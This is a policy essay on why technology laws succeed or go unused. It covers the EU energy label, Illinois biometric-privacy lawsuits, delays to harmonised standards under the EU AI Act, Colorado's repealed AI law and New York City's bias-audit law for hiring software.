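Since the 1990s, shops in the EU have had to display labels that grade appliances by energy efficiency. Manufacturers supply the labels, which now use grades from A to G. A shopper can compare two fridges by their grades without understanding kilowatt-hours.

In a 2024 survey cited in the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), 75 per cent of respondents said the EU energy label directly influenced their purchases of home appliances, though people may overstate how carefully they shop. The label's effect on energy use is harder to establish. The Commission estimates that labels and minimum efficiency rules together saved the average household €317 in 2024, and it credits labels with about 27 per cent of such savings, or roughly €86. The European Court of Auditors' *EU action on Ecodesign and Energy Labelling* (2020)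 found that the Commission's method overestimated savings, partly because it ignored non-compliance.

The Commission put non-compliance at 10 to 25 per cent of products in 2019 and thought it reduced the expected energy savings by about a tenth. Later inspections by 24 national authorities found minor or major problems with 82 per cent of the products they checked in shops and 97 per cent of those they checked online. The inspectors targeted products likely to have problems and counted faults in paperwork as well as missing labels, so the figures are a poor guide to the whole market. In Ireland, the energy authority SEAI inspected more than 25,000 products in shops in 2025 and found 16 per cent non-compliant. Over 90 per cent of washing machines, dishwashers and fridges passed, but almost half of tumble dryers, whose label changed that year, failed. Only one in five of the 55 websites checked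 had good compliance.

Sellers have less reason to display a bad grade than a good one. In January 2026, inspectors in seven countries checked 377 models in 36 online shops and found that less efficient products were less likely to have their labels properly displayed, according to The Brussels Times' *Energy labels missing from EU retailers’ pages, less efficient products affected* (2026). If the label were voluntary, it would probably be missing from even more of the products that shoppers most need warning about. Large online marketplaces themselves have no duty to display the labels, although a revision proposed in June would extend the rules to them, according to BEUC's *EU updates energy labelling rules*.

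The label has to be updated as well as enforced. By 2019 so many appliances had earned A+ or better that the EU decided to drop the plus grades and make the scale stricter. It aimed to keep most models out of class A for at least ten years, but within six, 90 per cent of registered washing machine models were in that class. With so many models graded the same, the label gives customers little help in choosing a washing machine, even when shops display it correctly.

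### The Illinois law that woke up

Illinois passed the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) in 2008. A company must tell people in writing what biometric data it is collecting, why and for how long, and get their written consent before it scans a fingerprint or face. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, plus legal fees.

Almost nobody sued at first, with about two suits a year from 2008 to 2016 by the law firm Duane Morris's count (2024). The table gives later figures from ILR's *A Bad Match* (2021), a paper by a business lobby that opposes the law. Defendants often move cases from state to federal court, so some cases may be counted in more than one column.

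| Year | Illinois state courts | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4 | 11 |
| 2016 | 3 | 10 |
| 2017 | 58 | 34 |
| 2018 | 74 | 27 |
| 2019 | 286 | 82 |
| 2020 | 95 | 153 |

*The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) identifies 909 federal cases between January 2015 and September 2024. It counts federal cases differently but shows the same steep rise, from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020.

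Widman (2018), a lawyer writing as the first wave of suits arrived, pointed to the fixed damages and the recoverable fees. Both had been in the Act from the beginning, so they explain why the law attracted lawyers but not why lawyers took nine years to use it. A likelier trigger is the first class-wide settlement, which a court approved in 2016. It was for $1.5 million and showed that such claims could pay. At $1,000 each, 500 workers who use a fingerprint clock have a claim worth $500,000, and a lawyer who takes a third earns about $167,000. Employers had also been installing more biometric equipment, so there were more potential claims.

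Court rulings then changed plaintiffs' chances of winning. In December 2017 an appeal court ruled against Stacy Rosenbach, who had sued the Six Flags amusement parks for taking her 14-year-old son's fingerprint. Growth in state filings slowed the next year, and federal filings fell. In January 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court sided with Rosenbach and held that people could sue without showing actual injury. State filings almost quadrupled that year.

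In February 2023 the same court ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that every scan could count as a separate violation. Filings rose from 74 in the two months before the ruling to 122 in the two months after, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Biometric Privacy Cases Jump 65% After Seminal Ruling* (2023). A worker who clocks in and out on 250 days a year makes 500 scans, which could in theory be worth $500,000. Illinois amended the Act in August 2024 so that people can still sue but can recover only once for repeated scans by the same method, which reduces that worker's claim to $1,000. The amendment also allows written consent by electronic signature.

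By then the law had produced large settlements. In 2021 judges approved settlements of $650 million with Facebook and $25 million with the payroll company ADP. In the Facebook case, each claimant received about $350 and the lawyers received $97.5 million. ILR argues that such suits enrich lawyers and punish companies for paperwork errors that hurt nobody. *Who Benefits from BIPA* (2023), a study by the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, found that 88 per cent of the suits were disputes between employers and workers over timekeeping.

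These figures measure lawsuits, and nobody has counted how many Illinois employers now ask for consent or have stopped using fingerprint time clocks. Ignoring the law has become expensive, but the evidence that companies follow it is indirect.

An unused law can also come into use without private lawsuits. Texas has had a similar statute since 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce. The attorney general filed the first suit under it in 2022, against Facebook's parent company Meta, which agreed in 2024 to pay $1.4 billion.

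### Comparing used and unused schemes

The table rates these schemes, and several from earlier sections, on the five conditions of use. "Gain" excludes penalties, which belong under "checking". A dash means the condition hardly applies.

| Case | Used? | Readiness | Coverage | Gain | Counterpart | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website certificates, public sites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
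| PCI DSS, large merchants, end of 2007 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| EU energy label | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Cyber Essentials, large firms | About half | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Illinois law, from 2019 | In court | Yes | Yes | No | – | Yes |
| PCI DSS, large merchants, early 2006 | Little | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Illinois law, 2008–2016 | Little | Yes | Partly | No | – | No |
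| Cookie consent | In form | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Do Not Track | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| EU qualified signature | Little | Partly | – | No | Partly | – |
| GDPR certificates | Little | Partly | – | No | No | – |

All of the used schemes, and none of the unused ones, have a "yes" under counterpart or checking. In the used schemes, someone outside the company, such as a customer, a bank or a claimant's lawyer, put companies that stayed out at a disadvantage. Global Privacy Control also fits the pattern, because California enforced the duty irregularly and a minority of sites obeyed.

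Readiness does not separate used laws from unused ones nearly as well. All the used schemes had the necessary standards and institutions in place, but so did the cookie rules and the early Illinois law. Readiness makes it possible to use a law but doesn't give anyone a reason to act. Coverage has the same weakness as an explanation, since most cookie banners broke a law that clearly applied to them.

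The benefit to users matters most when a scheme is optional. Large merchants were slow to adopt the card standard for its own benefits, but they complied when their banks faced fines. Polish residents faced no such penalty. Although public bodies had to accept qualified signatures, residents hardly used them because they gained too little.

Several of these ratings are debatable. A browser warning could count as either checking or a counterpart's refusal, but the result would be the same. Cyber Essentials counts as a used scheme only among larger firms. The rating for cookie consent depends on whether a visitor who clicks "accept" without reading has done their part.

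### Weaknesses of the comparison

With eleven cases and five conditions, many other explanations would fit equally well. Causes also tend to occur together. Website certificates became free while browser warnings spread, and Visa combined fines with incentives. The before-and-after cases help separate the causes, particularly Illinois, where filings changed direction after court rulings on the same statute. But fingerprint clocks were becoming more common there throughout, which may also have affected filings.

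Hindsight is a more serious problem, because anyone filling in the table already knows how each case ended. A researcher writing in 2016 would have counted the Illinois law as a failure and might have blamed its obscure subject. The law already included the right to sue, so a rating based on its text would have been "yes" for checking. The table has "no" because hardly anyone was suing, which comes close to explaining the law's lack of use by its lack of use. The counterpart condition has the same weakness, since a bank that accepts signatures is already using the signature scheme.

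A fairer test would rate schemes before their outcomes are known. The US Cyber Trust Mark, for example, currently fails on readiness, and no buyer requires it. If manufacturers adopt it widely before a large buyer requires it, the outside-pressure explanation will look weaker.

### Harmless non-use and harmful use

Low use is not always a failure. The EU's energy label regulation includes a safeguard procedure for disagreements between countries over action against a product. The European Commission notes that the procedure has never been used, but it may still be worth having in case it is needed. The early Illinois law may also have done little harm by going unused while few companies scanned fingerprints, though its disuse became harder to excuse as the scanners spread.

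A heavily used law can also be a problem if it keeps people using a technology they would otherwise have dropped. Lior (2025), in *Video Killed the Radio Star*, studies the fax machine, which American health and financial companies still make customers use. The companies say that faxing protects privacy and satisfies regulators. Lior considers this only part of the explanation. The main reasons, according to Lior, are that organisations are slow to change and that legislation and official practice favour familiar equipment because replacing it might expose private data.

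Utah's digital signature law and rules that favour the fax both tied people to a particular technology. The technology Utah chose never caught on, and most consumers no longer own a fax machine. The fax rules would still look more successful if judged by uptake rate alone. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of tying people to an unsuitable technology by specifying a result, such as confidential delivery, and leaving the method open, although a vague result is harder to check.

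Lior acknowledges that old equipment can be more reliable in an emergency and that governments may have security reasons to keep it for internal use. Old and new technologies also mix. For example, customers without a fax machine can now send faxes through online services, which lack the privacy advantages that supposedly justify faxing.

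## Rules that wait for a technical standard or a start date

When lawmakers specify a result but not the method, they usually rely on someone else to supply the details. A committee may have to agree on a technical standard, or a minister may have to choose a start date. Until they do, the rule has been passed but nobody can use it. In the comparison above, used and unused laws differed little in readiness, but a few technology laws have failed only because they weren't ready.

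### Three missing parts

Since 1998, US copyright law has protected online services from paying damages for what their users upload, if the services meet certain conditions. One condition, in Section 512(i), is that they accommodate "standard technical measures", which are tools copyright owners use to identify or protect their works. A tool counts only if copyright owners and online services developed it by broad consensus in an open process and it doesn't impose substantial costs on the services.

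No tool has met this definition in 28 years. Online services have little reason to agree on one, because until they do, they keep their legal protection without having to accommodate anything. YouTube's Content ID matches uploads against a database of copyrighted works, but YouTube built it alone and controls who can use it. A 2022 Senate bill would have let the Librarian of Congress designate suitable tools, but Congress did not pass it.

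The EU's GDPR lets organisations use standardised icons alongside text to explain what they do with personal data. Someone could then see from a symbol, without reading the privacy policy, that a website passes data to other companies. Article 12 lets the European Commission decide what the icons should convey but sets no deadline, and the Commission has not done so in the eight years since the GDPR took effect. Researchers have designed several sets of icons, and any website can adopt one, but visitors will not learn a symbol that they see on only a few sites.

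Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 would have required commercial pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. The government set a start date of 15 July 2019, but weeks beforehand it announced a delay because it had failed to notify the European Commission of the standards for age checks, as EU law then required. In October 2019 it decided not to bring the rules into force. Companies that had built age-check systems in time for 2019 had spent money preparing for a requirement that never took effect. Parliament later replaced the rules with the Online Safety Act 2023, and pornography sites have had to run effective age checks since July 2025, six years after the original date.

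### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

The EU's AI Act depends on more things outside its own text than any of these laws. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts job applicants' CVs as a high-risk use. The Act requires that people can effectively oversee such a system, but it does not specify what warnings a software company must show recruiters or how to test whether recruiters notice mistakes. Harmonised standards are supposed to provide these details.

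CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, are writing the standards. A notified body is an organisation that a government has designated to assess products under EU law.

| Step | Who acts | Who can block or delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | European Parliament and national governments | Either of them, by refusing to agree on the law |
| Request for a standard | European Commission | The Commission, by not asking, or the standards bodies, by declining |
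| Drafting | Experts in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Experts who cannot agree, or national bodies that vote against a draft |
| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | The Commission, by finding that the standard falls short of the law |
| Presumption of conformity | Automatic after citation | Parliament or a member state, by a formal objection that may lead the Commission to withdraw the citation |
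| Assessment of the system | The provider or a notified body | A notified body that refuses a certificate, or a government that is slow to designate notified bodies |

A process with this many steps is likely to run late even if nobody obstructs it. Suppose that each of five bodies has an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time, and that one body's delay does not affect the others. The chance that all five finish on time is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

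The European Commission has limited control over the slowest step, drafting the standards. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that drafting is a private activity based on consensus. Seven Commission officials attend the joint committee as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not write the standards or vote. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

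The Commission has also become more careful about which standards it cites. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them, and that the Commission must monitor the work closely. The Commission responded with new guidance for its officials and a revised template for requests. When it relied on outside consultants to check standards, faults often emerged only at the citation stage, and the standards were then rejected or revised again. For the AI standards it is using its own staff, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Closer checking takes time, but it makes companies less likely to build their products around a standard that later loses its legal effect.

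If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity. The European Ombudsman asked whether it would do this to replace deficient standards. No common specifications were available when lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules. Writing them would require technical work that the Commission normally leaves to industry, and companies might have to adapt twice if the harmonised standards later differed.

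### Who should write the standards

The Ombudsman's inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. The group argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, and to make consultants name their clients. When the group asked for some of these documents, the Commission replied that it did not hold records of the experts' affiliations or receive the minutes directly.

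On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to address the concerns. The Ombudsman still asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Greater openness could slow the drafting, since more people would have grounds to object. But the standards will help determine what counts as adequate protection against, for example, a biased hiring tool, and people who distrust the process can challenge its results later. A member state can object that a standard is too weak even after companies have started using it, and it would be better to find the problem before then.

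### Missing standards and outside assessment

Companies can comply with the AI Act without harmonised standards, but they then have to interpret the requirements themselves and prove they have met them. Some also lose the option of assessing their own systems.

The company selling CV-sorting software can assess its own product with or without harmonised standards. A company selling a biometric system, such as remote face recognition, can do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it has to pay a notified body to do the assessment. Similar rules apply to AI inside regulated products. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied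 standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Late standards therefore increase the demand for notified bodies, and the Omnibus is meant to increase the supply. A testing organisation that already assesses products such as medical devices can submit a single application under both the product law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for this. The Omnibus also introduces codes for the kinds of AI each notified body is competent to assess.

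Existing notified bodies that meet certain conditions may assess high-risk AI in products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The rules for AI in products start on 2 August 2028, so governments will have about six months to process any applications filed at the deadline.

### One standard in 41 months

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, about a year before lawmakers adopted the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. The Commission revised the request that June and extended the deadline to August, but the two bodies missed that one too.

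In October 2025 the two organisations announced measures to speed up the work, according to Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*. They approved the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July.

The Commission has since cited the standard in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the citation to 14 October 2026. The European Parliament's timeline gives October as the month of publication, but that is when the standard gained its legal effect. Companies had already been able to read it for about three months.

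The first citation came 41 months after the first request, and 38 of those months had passed before the standard was published. The Commission's review was quick by comparison. This is only one standard, and it may have been easier to write than the others because standards committees were already familiar with quality management.

The standard EN 18286 tells a company how to organise its AI development, including who is responsible for what and which documents to keep. This supports compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system itself, such as suitable data, human oversight and accuracy. A company that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its CV-sorting software, for example, meets these requirements. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". Standards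 on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among others, were unfinished in October.

By October, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers companies to a code of practice, which does not give a presumption of conformity.

The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and several member states had yet to name their enforcement bodies, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. The Commission had released draft guidelines by mid-June, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The high-risk rules were originally due to start less than two months later, on 2 August 2026.

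### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before those rules would have started. The Journal shows that Parliament voted on it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, though Parliament's own timeline gives 29 May as the adoption date. The two institutions signed it on 8 July.

The postponement gives standalone systems, such as CV-sorting software, 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, and AI inside regulated products 12 more months. The Commission had proposed that the rules apply to standalone systems six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and to products twelve months after. The present dates would have been the latest possible ones. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, so companies know when the rules will start but have no guarantee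 that the standards will be ready by then.

The Commission's six months give a rough test of whether the remaining standards will arrive in time. To give companies six months before December 2027, the Commission would have to cite the standards by 2 June 2027. If citing them again takes three months, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish them by early March, three months from now.

The Omnibus also creates several new tasks that others must complete before companies know exactly what to do.

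| Missing part | Who supplies it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws | Commission | By 1 August 2027 |
| Rules on where product laws already give equal protection | Commission | By 2 August 2027 |
| Guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale | Commission | By 2 September 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Commission | To apply by 2 August 2028 |
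| Standards that help companies meet the AI Act and product laws together | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | No fixed date |

Some of these tasks should make compliance cheaper, for example by letting a manufacturer avoid proving the same thing under two laws. But the manufacturer may not learn which AI Act requirements it can skip until August 2027, a year before the rules apply to it. The Omnibus also removes some dependencies. For example, the Commission no longer has to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, so companies can design their own without waiting.

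### The case for waiting

In the Omnibus's preamble, the European Parliament and Council argue that applying the rules without standards or national authorities would greatly increase costs and could lead to differing interpretations across the EU. This fear is reasonable, since a company selling hiring software in five countries might face five views of what effective oversight means and have to redesign its product for each. Banks' credit-scoring systems can count as high-risk, and Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks welcomed the extra time.

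Postponement can also encourage companies to put off their preparations. Suppose preparing now costs 100, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the eventual standard will require changes costing another 50. The expected cost is 100 + 0.4 × 50, or 120. A company that waits for the standard pays 130 if the start date holds, because it has to rush, but only 100 if lawmakers postpone the rules again. If *d* is the chance that the date holds, waiting costs on average

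130*d* + 100(1 − *d*) = 100 + 30*d*

This is less than 120 whenever *d* is below two-thirds. These costs are invented, but they show how a postponement can affect behaviour without changing any requirement. A company that was 90 per cent sure of the August 2026 date had a reason to prepare early. If the Omnibus has left it only 50 per cent sure of the next date, it will do better to wait. If many companies wait, lawmakers will hear in 2027 that industry is not ready.

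In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects that the delay does not address what is wrong with the Act. Raposo thinks the EU regulates AI too heavily and demands too much of high-risk systems, and regards the Omnibus's changes as "more cosmetic than real" and the delay as only giving the EU more time.

Raposo is right that standards can't solve the problem if the requirements are too demanding. A standard makes it easier to work out what the law means, but a company still has to do the testing, record-keeping and oversight it requires. The Omnibus leaves most of these requirements in place. But "cosmetic" is too strong a word for a law that narrows the definition of a safety component, moves machinery out of most of the Act and extends simplified documentation from small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones. It also weakens a duty that already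 applied. Companies used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff, and now only have to take measures to support it.

Adoption of the first standard, EN 18286, is a partial test of this disagreement. If missing standards were the main obstacle, companies should begin adopting it well before December 2027. If the requirements cost too much, few will adopt it until they have to. But slow adoption would not prove Raposo right, because companies may instead be expecting another postponement.

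### Colorado's repeated delays

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent their systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its start date of 1 February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the start to 30 June 2026.

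In May 2026, before the law had ever applied, legislators repealed it and passed a narrower one. The new law drops the duty of reasonable care and focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them. It is due to start on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's delays came from disagreement over what its law should require, which is closer to the problem Raposo sees in the EU. The original law referred companies to two existing documents, ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, so it was not waiting for a technical standard. The extra time gave opponents a chance to change the law, and companies that had waited avoided the cost of preparing for duties that no longer exist.

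### Late use or no use

These examples are a biased sample and may overstate how strongly delay predicts non-use, because people remember laws that never started and forget those that started a year late and then worked normally. Britain's age checks show that lawmakers can abandon one law and still achieve its aim through another. Late standards may also have little to do with why a law fails. For example, qualified electronic signatures did not become popular even after the standards for them arrived in 2003.

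A better predictor is who loses if the missing part doesn't arrive. American online services lose nothing without standard technical measures, so they have no reason to give the agreement those measures require. The Commission faces no penalty for failing to produce privacy icons, and companies can comply with the GDPR without them.

The AI Act is different because its high-risk duties will start on a fixed date whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late, companies would have to meet vague requirements without a presumption of conformity, and could face large fines if they failed. This gives the companies whose experts sit on the drafting committee a strong interest in finishing the standards. The Commission can also write common specifications, a power that has no equivalent in American copyright law.

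That pressure works only if companies believe the date will hold. Lawmakers have already moved it once because the standards were late, which showed that unfinished standards can bring more time. There is no sign that companies slowed the drafting on purpose, and a long technical process with many participants is enough to explain the delay. But a company that dislikes the rules now has less reason to hurry. It still seems most likely that the AI Act will be used, but late, because it has fixed dates, a fallback and one finished standard. If lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules again in 2027, the Act would start to resemble Colorado's.

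Even if the rules start on time, some systems will stay outside them. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market on the start date until their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council clarify that this covers new units of the same model as well as those already sold. A company that launches its CV-sorting software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Many AI products change too often to keep the exemption for long, but a simple scoring tool might keep it for years. The 16-month postponement gave companies more time to launch exempt systems.

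## Mandatory audits of AI systems

The EU's high-risk rules will not apply to sellers of CV-sorting software until December 2027. New York City has regulated employers that use such software since July 2023, without waiting for a technical standard. Its Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance*, a study by Wright and colleagues.

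### Two duties and no pass mark

The city enacted the law in late 2021. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then held two rounds of rule-making and postponed enforcement twice. When enforcement began on 5 July 2023, the rules, the agency and a small market of auditors were in place, so a lack of readiness can explain little of what followed.

An employer covered by the law must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates that it uses an automated tool. Candidates can ask for a human to review their application, but the employer has to agree only if another law requires it, such as a disability law.

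The Local Law 144 audit covers race and sex but not age, disability or pregnancy. In 2023, the US federal government reached its first settlement in a case of algorithmic hiring bias, which involved software that automatically rejected older applicants. A Local Law 144 audit would not have had to test that software for age bias.

Local Law 144 requires employers only to measure bias in their software and publish the figures, although some news outlets initially reported that employers would have to prove the software was free from bias. An employer whose tool selects men twice as often as women can comply fully with the law, but it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

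### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group's success rate with that of the most successful group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 for men and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women.

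US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method may be discriminating. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and a court can find discrimination when the ratio is above 0.8 or none when it is below. In the example, selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.78. With so few applicants, chance can determine which side of 0.8 the ratio falls on.

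Some tools score applicants without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, the middle score in the sample. This can be misleading if the employer interviews only the top scorers. Suppose 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median. The audit would report only the ratio of women's rate to men's, which is 0.82. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, and they are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

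### Which tools count

The law applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Wright and colleagues found no vendor offering a tool that fully replaces it, so nearly everything depends on what "substantially assist" means. Under the city's rules, a tool's score or ranking counts in three situations:

- the employer relies on it alone;
- the employer gives it more weight than any other factor;
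- the employer uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's view.

Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. Suppose one gives the software's score a weight of 40 per cent, and an interview and a work sample 30 per cent each. The score has the most weight, so this employer needs an audit. The other gives the score 30 per cent and the other two factors 35 per cent each, so it doesn't need one. A candidate applying to both cannot know the weights.

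Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and it provides no formal way to challenge their decision. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition of what the law covers, according to earlier research by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues summarise. Regulators often let companies work out whether a rule applies to them, but a tax authority, for example, can examine a company's books afterwards.

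### Few audits and many possible reasons

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers. Besides the 18 audit reports, the students found notices telling candidates about an automated tool on 13 of the websites, or 3 per cent.

The rest are cases of null compliance, which has many possible causes besides breaking the law. An employer may use no automated tool, or may give a tool's score too little weight for the law to apply. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have paid for an audit and decided that publishing the result was too risky, or published the report where the students could not find it. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because employers may send notices by email or post.

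A longer search by Gerchick and colleagues also found few audits. They looked for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024 and counted 116 in 44 reports, since one report can cover several tools or jobs. About 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had a published audit. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of these companies use applicant tracking software.

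The gap between 2 and 98 per cent overstates the problem, because some tracking software only stores applications and not every large company hires in New York. But for 2 per cent to represent full compliance, only about ten of the 500 companies could be using a covered tool there, which is hard to believe when tools for ranking candidates are so widely sold.

Some employers may have stopped using such tools because of the law. An employer could switch off the scoring feature for New York jobs and keep the rest of the software. Nobody can tell how many did so without a count of the employers that used covered tools before July 2023. If many gave them up, the low number of audits would partly reflect a real change in hiring. Whether applicants benefited would depend on how biased the people who took over the screening were, and no law requires employers to publish that.

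### Why the published results look good

The students found 13 distinct audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, 96 per cent of which were above 0.8. These results offer limited reassurance because the tools may not be typical and about 20 per cent of the ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. The city's rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

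Many applicants also decline to state their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues show that the tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule when these applicants are counted. In a hypothetical case, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the published ratio for women is 0.9. Another 40 applicants left the question blank, and the tool advanced 10 of them. If all 40 were women, the ratio would be 0.79, below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

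| Who the 40 applicants were | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 50% | 45% | 0.90 |
| All women | 50% | 39% | 0.79 |
| All men | 43% | 45% | 0.95 |

The true ratio is probably between those in the last two rows, but the auditor cannot tell where. A tool with a published ratio of 0.9 could actually fall below the threshold.

Audits that pool data from several employers can also hide bias. For example, a tool might advance 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women at a bank, and 50 of 100 men and 75 of 100 women at a hospital. The pooled figures would be 100 of 200 for both men and women, a ratio of 1, so a woman applying to the bank could not tell from them that the tool advances women there at half the rate of men. Gerchick and colleagues list opaque pooling among the audits' main faults, along with problematic uses of test data in place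 of real applications.

### Why silence pays

Publishing a bad result creates liability, the L in the decision rule. Federal regulators would normally learn of a biased tool only through a complaint, but they and any rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published ratio of 0.6 to decide which tool to investigate.

Fines start at $500 a day and can reach $547,500 a year for a single violation. The law does not specify whether an employer commits one violation per tool, per job advert or per applicant. An employer with hundreds of applicants might therefore owe far more, but because nobody can calculate the total, it is unlikely to deter employers.

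Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and publishing a bad ratio raises the chance of a $1.5 million discrimination suit by two percentage points, which adds $30,000 in expected costs. Suppose also that an employer that publishes nothing has a 5 per cent chance of the maximum fine for one violation, and that giving the software's score less weight would cost $10,000 a year in extra staff time. All these numbers are invented except the maximum fine.

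| Choice | Expected cost with a good ratio | Expected cost with a bad ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an audit | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Stay silent and keep the tool | $27,375 | $27,375 |
| Give the score less weight | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Moving outside the law is the cheapest choice for an employer, whatever its ratio. But it might be much more expensive for an employer that receives thousands of applications, because people would have to do work that the software now does. If moving outside the law cost $100,000, only employers with good ratios would publish them.

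In that case nearly every published ratio would be good, however biased the tools were across the city. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the high ratios they found. The published audits are self-selected, like the shops that applied for a privacy seal, except that here the employers with better results are the ones likely to publish.

An employer with a bad ratio would publish only if the chance of a fine exceeded about 9 per cent, because $50,000 is 9 per cent of $547,500. The 5 per cent chance assumed here is already a high estimate.

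### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews.

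The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of these may not be violations, because the auditors could not always establish whether a tool fell within the law either. One company can also account for several instances, so the count does not show that more than half of the companies had a problem.

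Even so, borderline cases alone can't explain such a large difference. If all 17 were real violations and included the one the city found, officials noticed only about 6 per cent of the violations at the companies they reviewed. At that rate, reviewing every employer every year would still have left the chance of detection below the 9 per cent needed in the invented example, so more inspections of the same quality would have achieved little.

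The Comptroller's audit found that the city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. The auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for residents, and three-quarters of those about hiring tools never reached the right department. A few more people may therefore have tried to complain, but misrouted calls probably don't fully explain why there were so few complaints.

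Candidates can't make a useful complaint unless they know the employer used an automated hiring tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that used one without the required audit. But an employer that skips the audit also has a strong reason to skip the notice telling candidates about the tool. A rejected applicant usually receives a short email and cannot tell from it whether a person or a program made the decision.

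### Separating the causes

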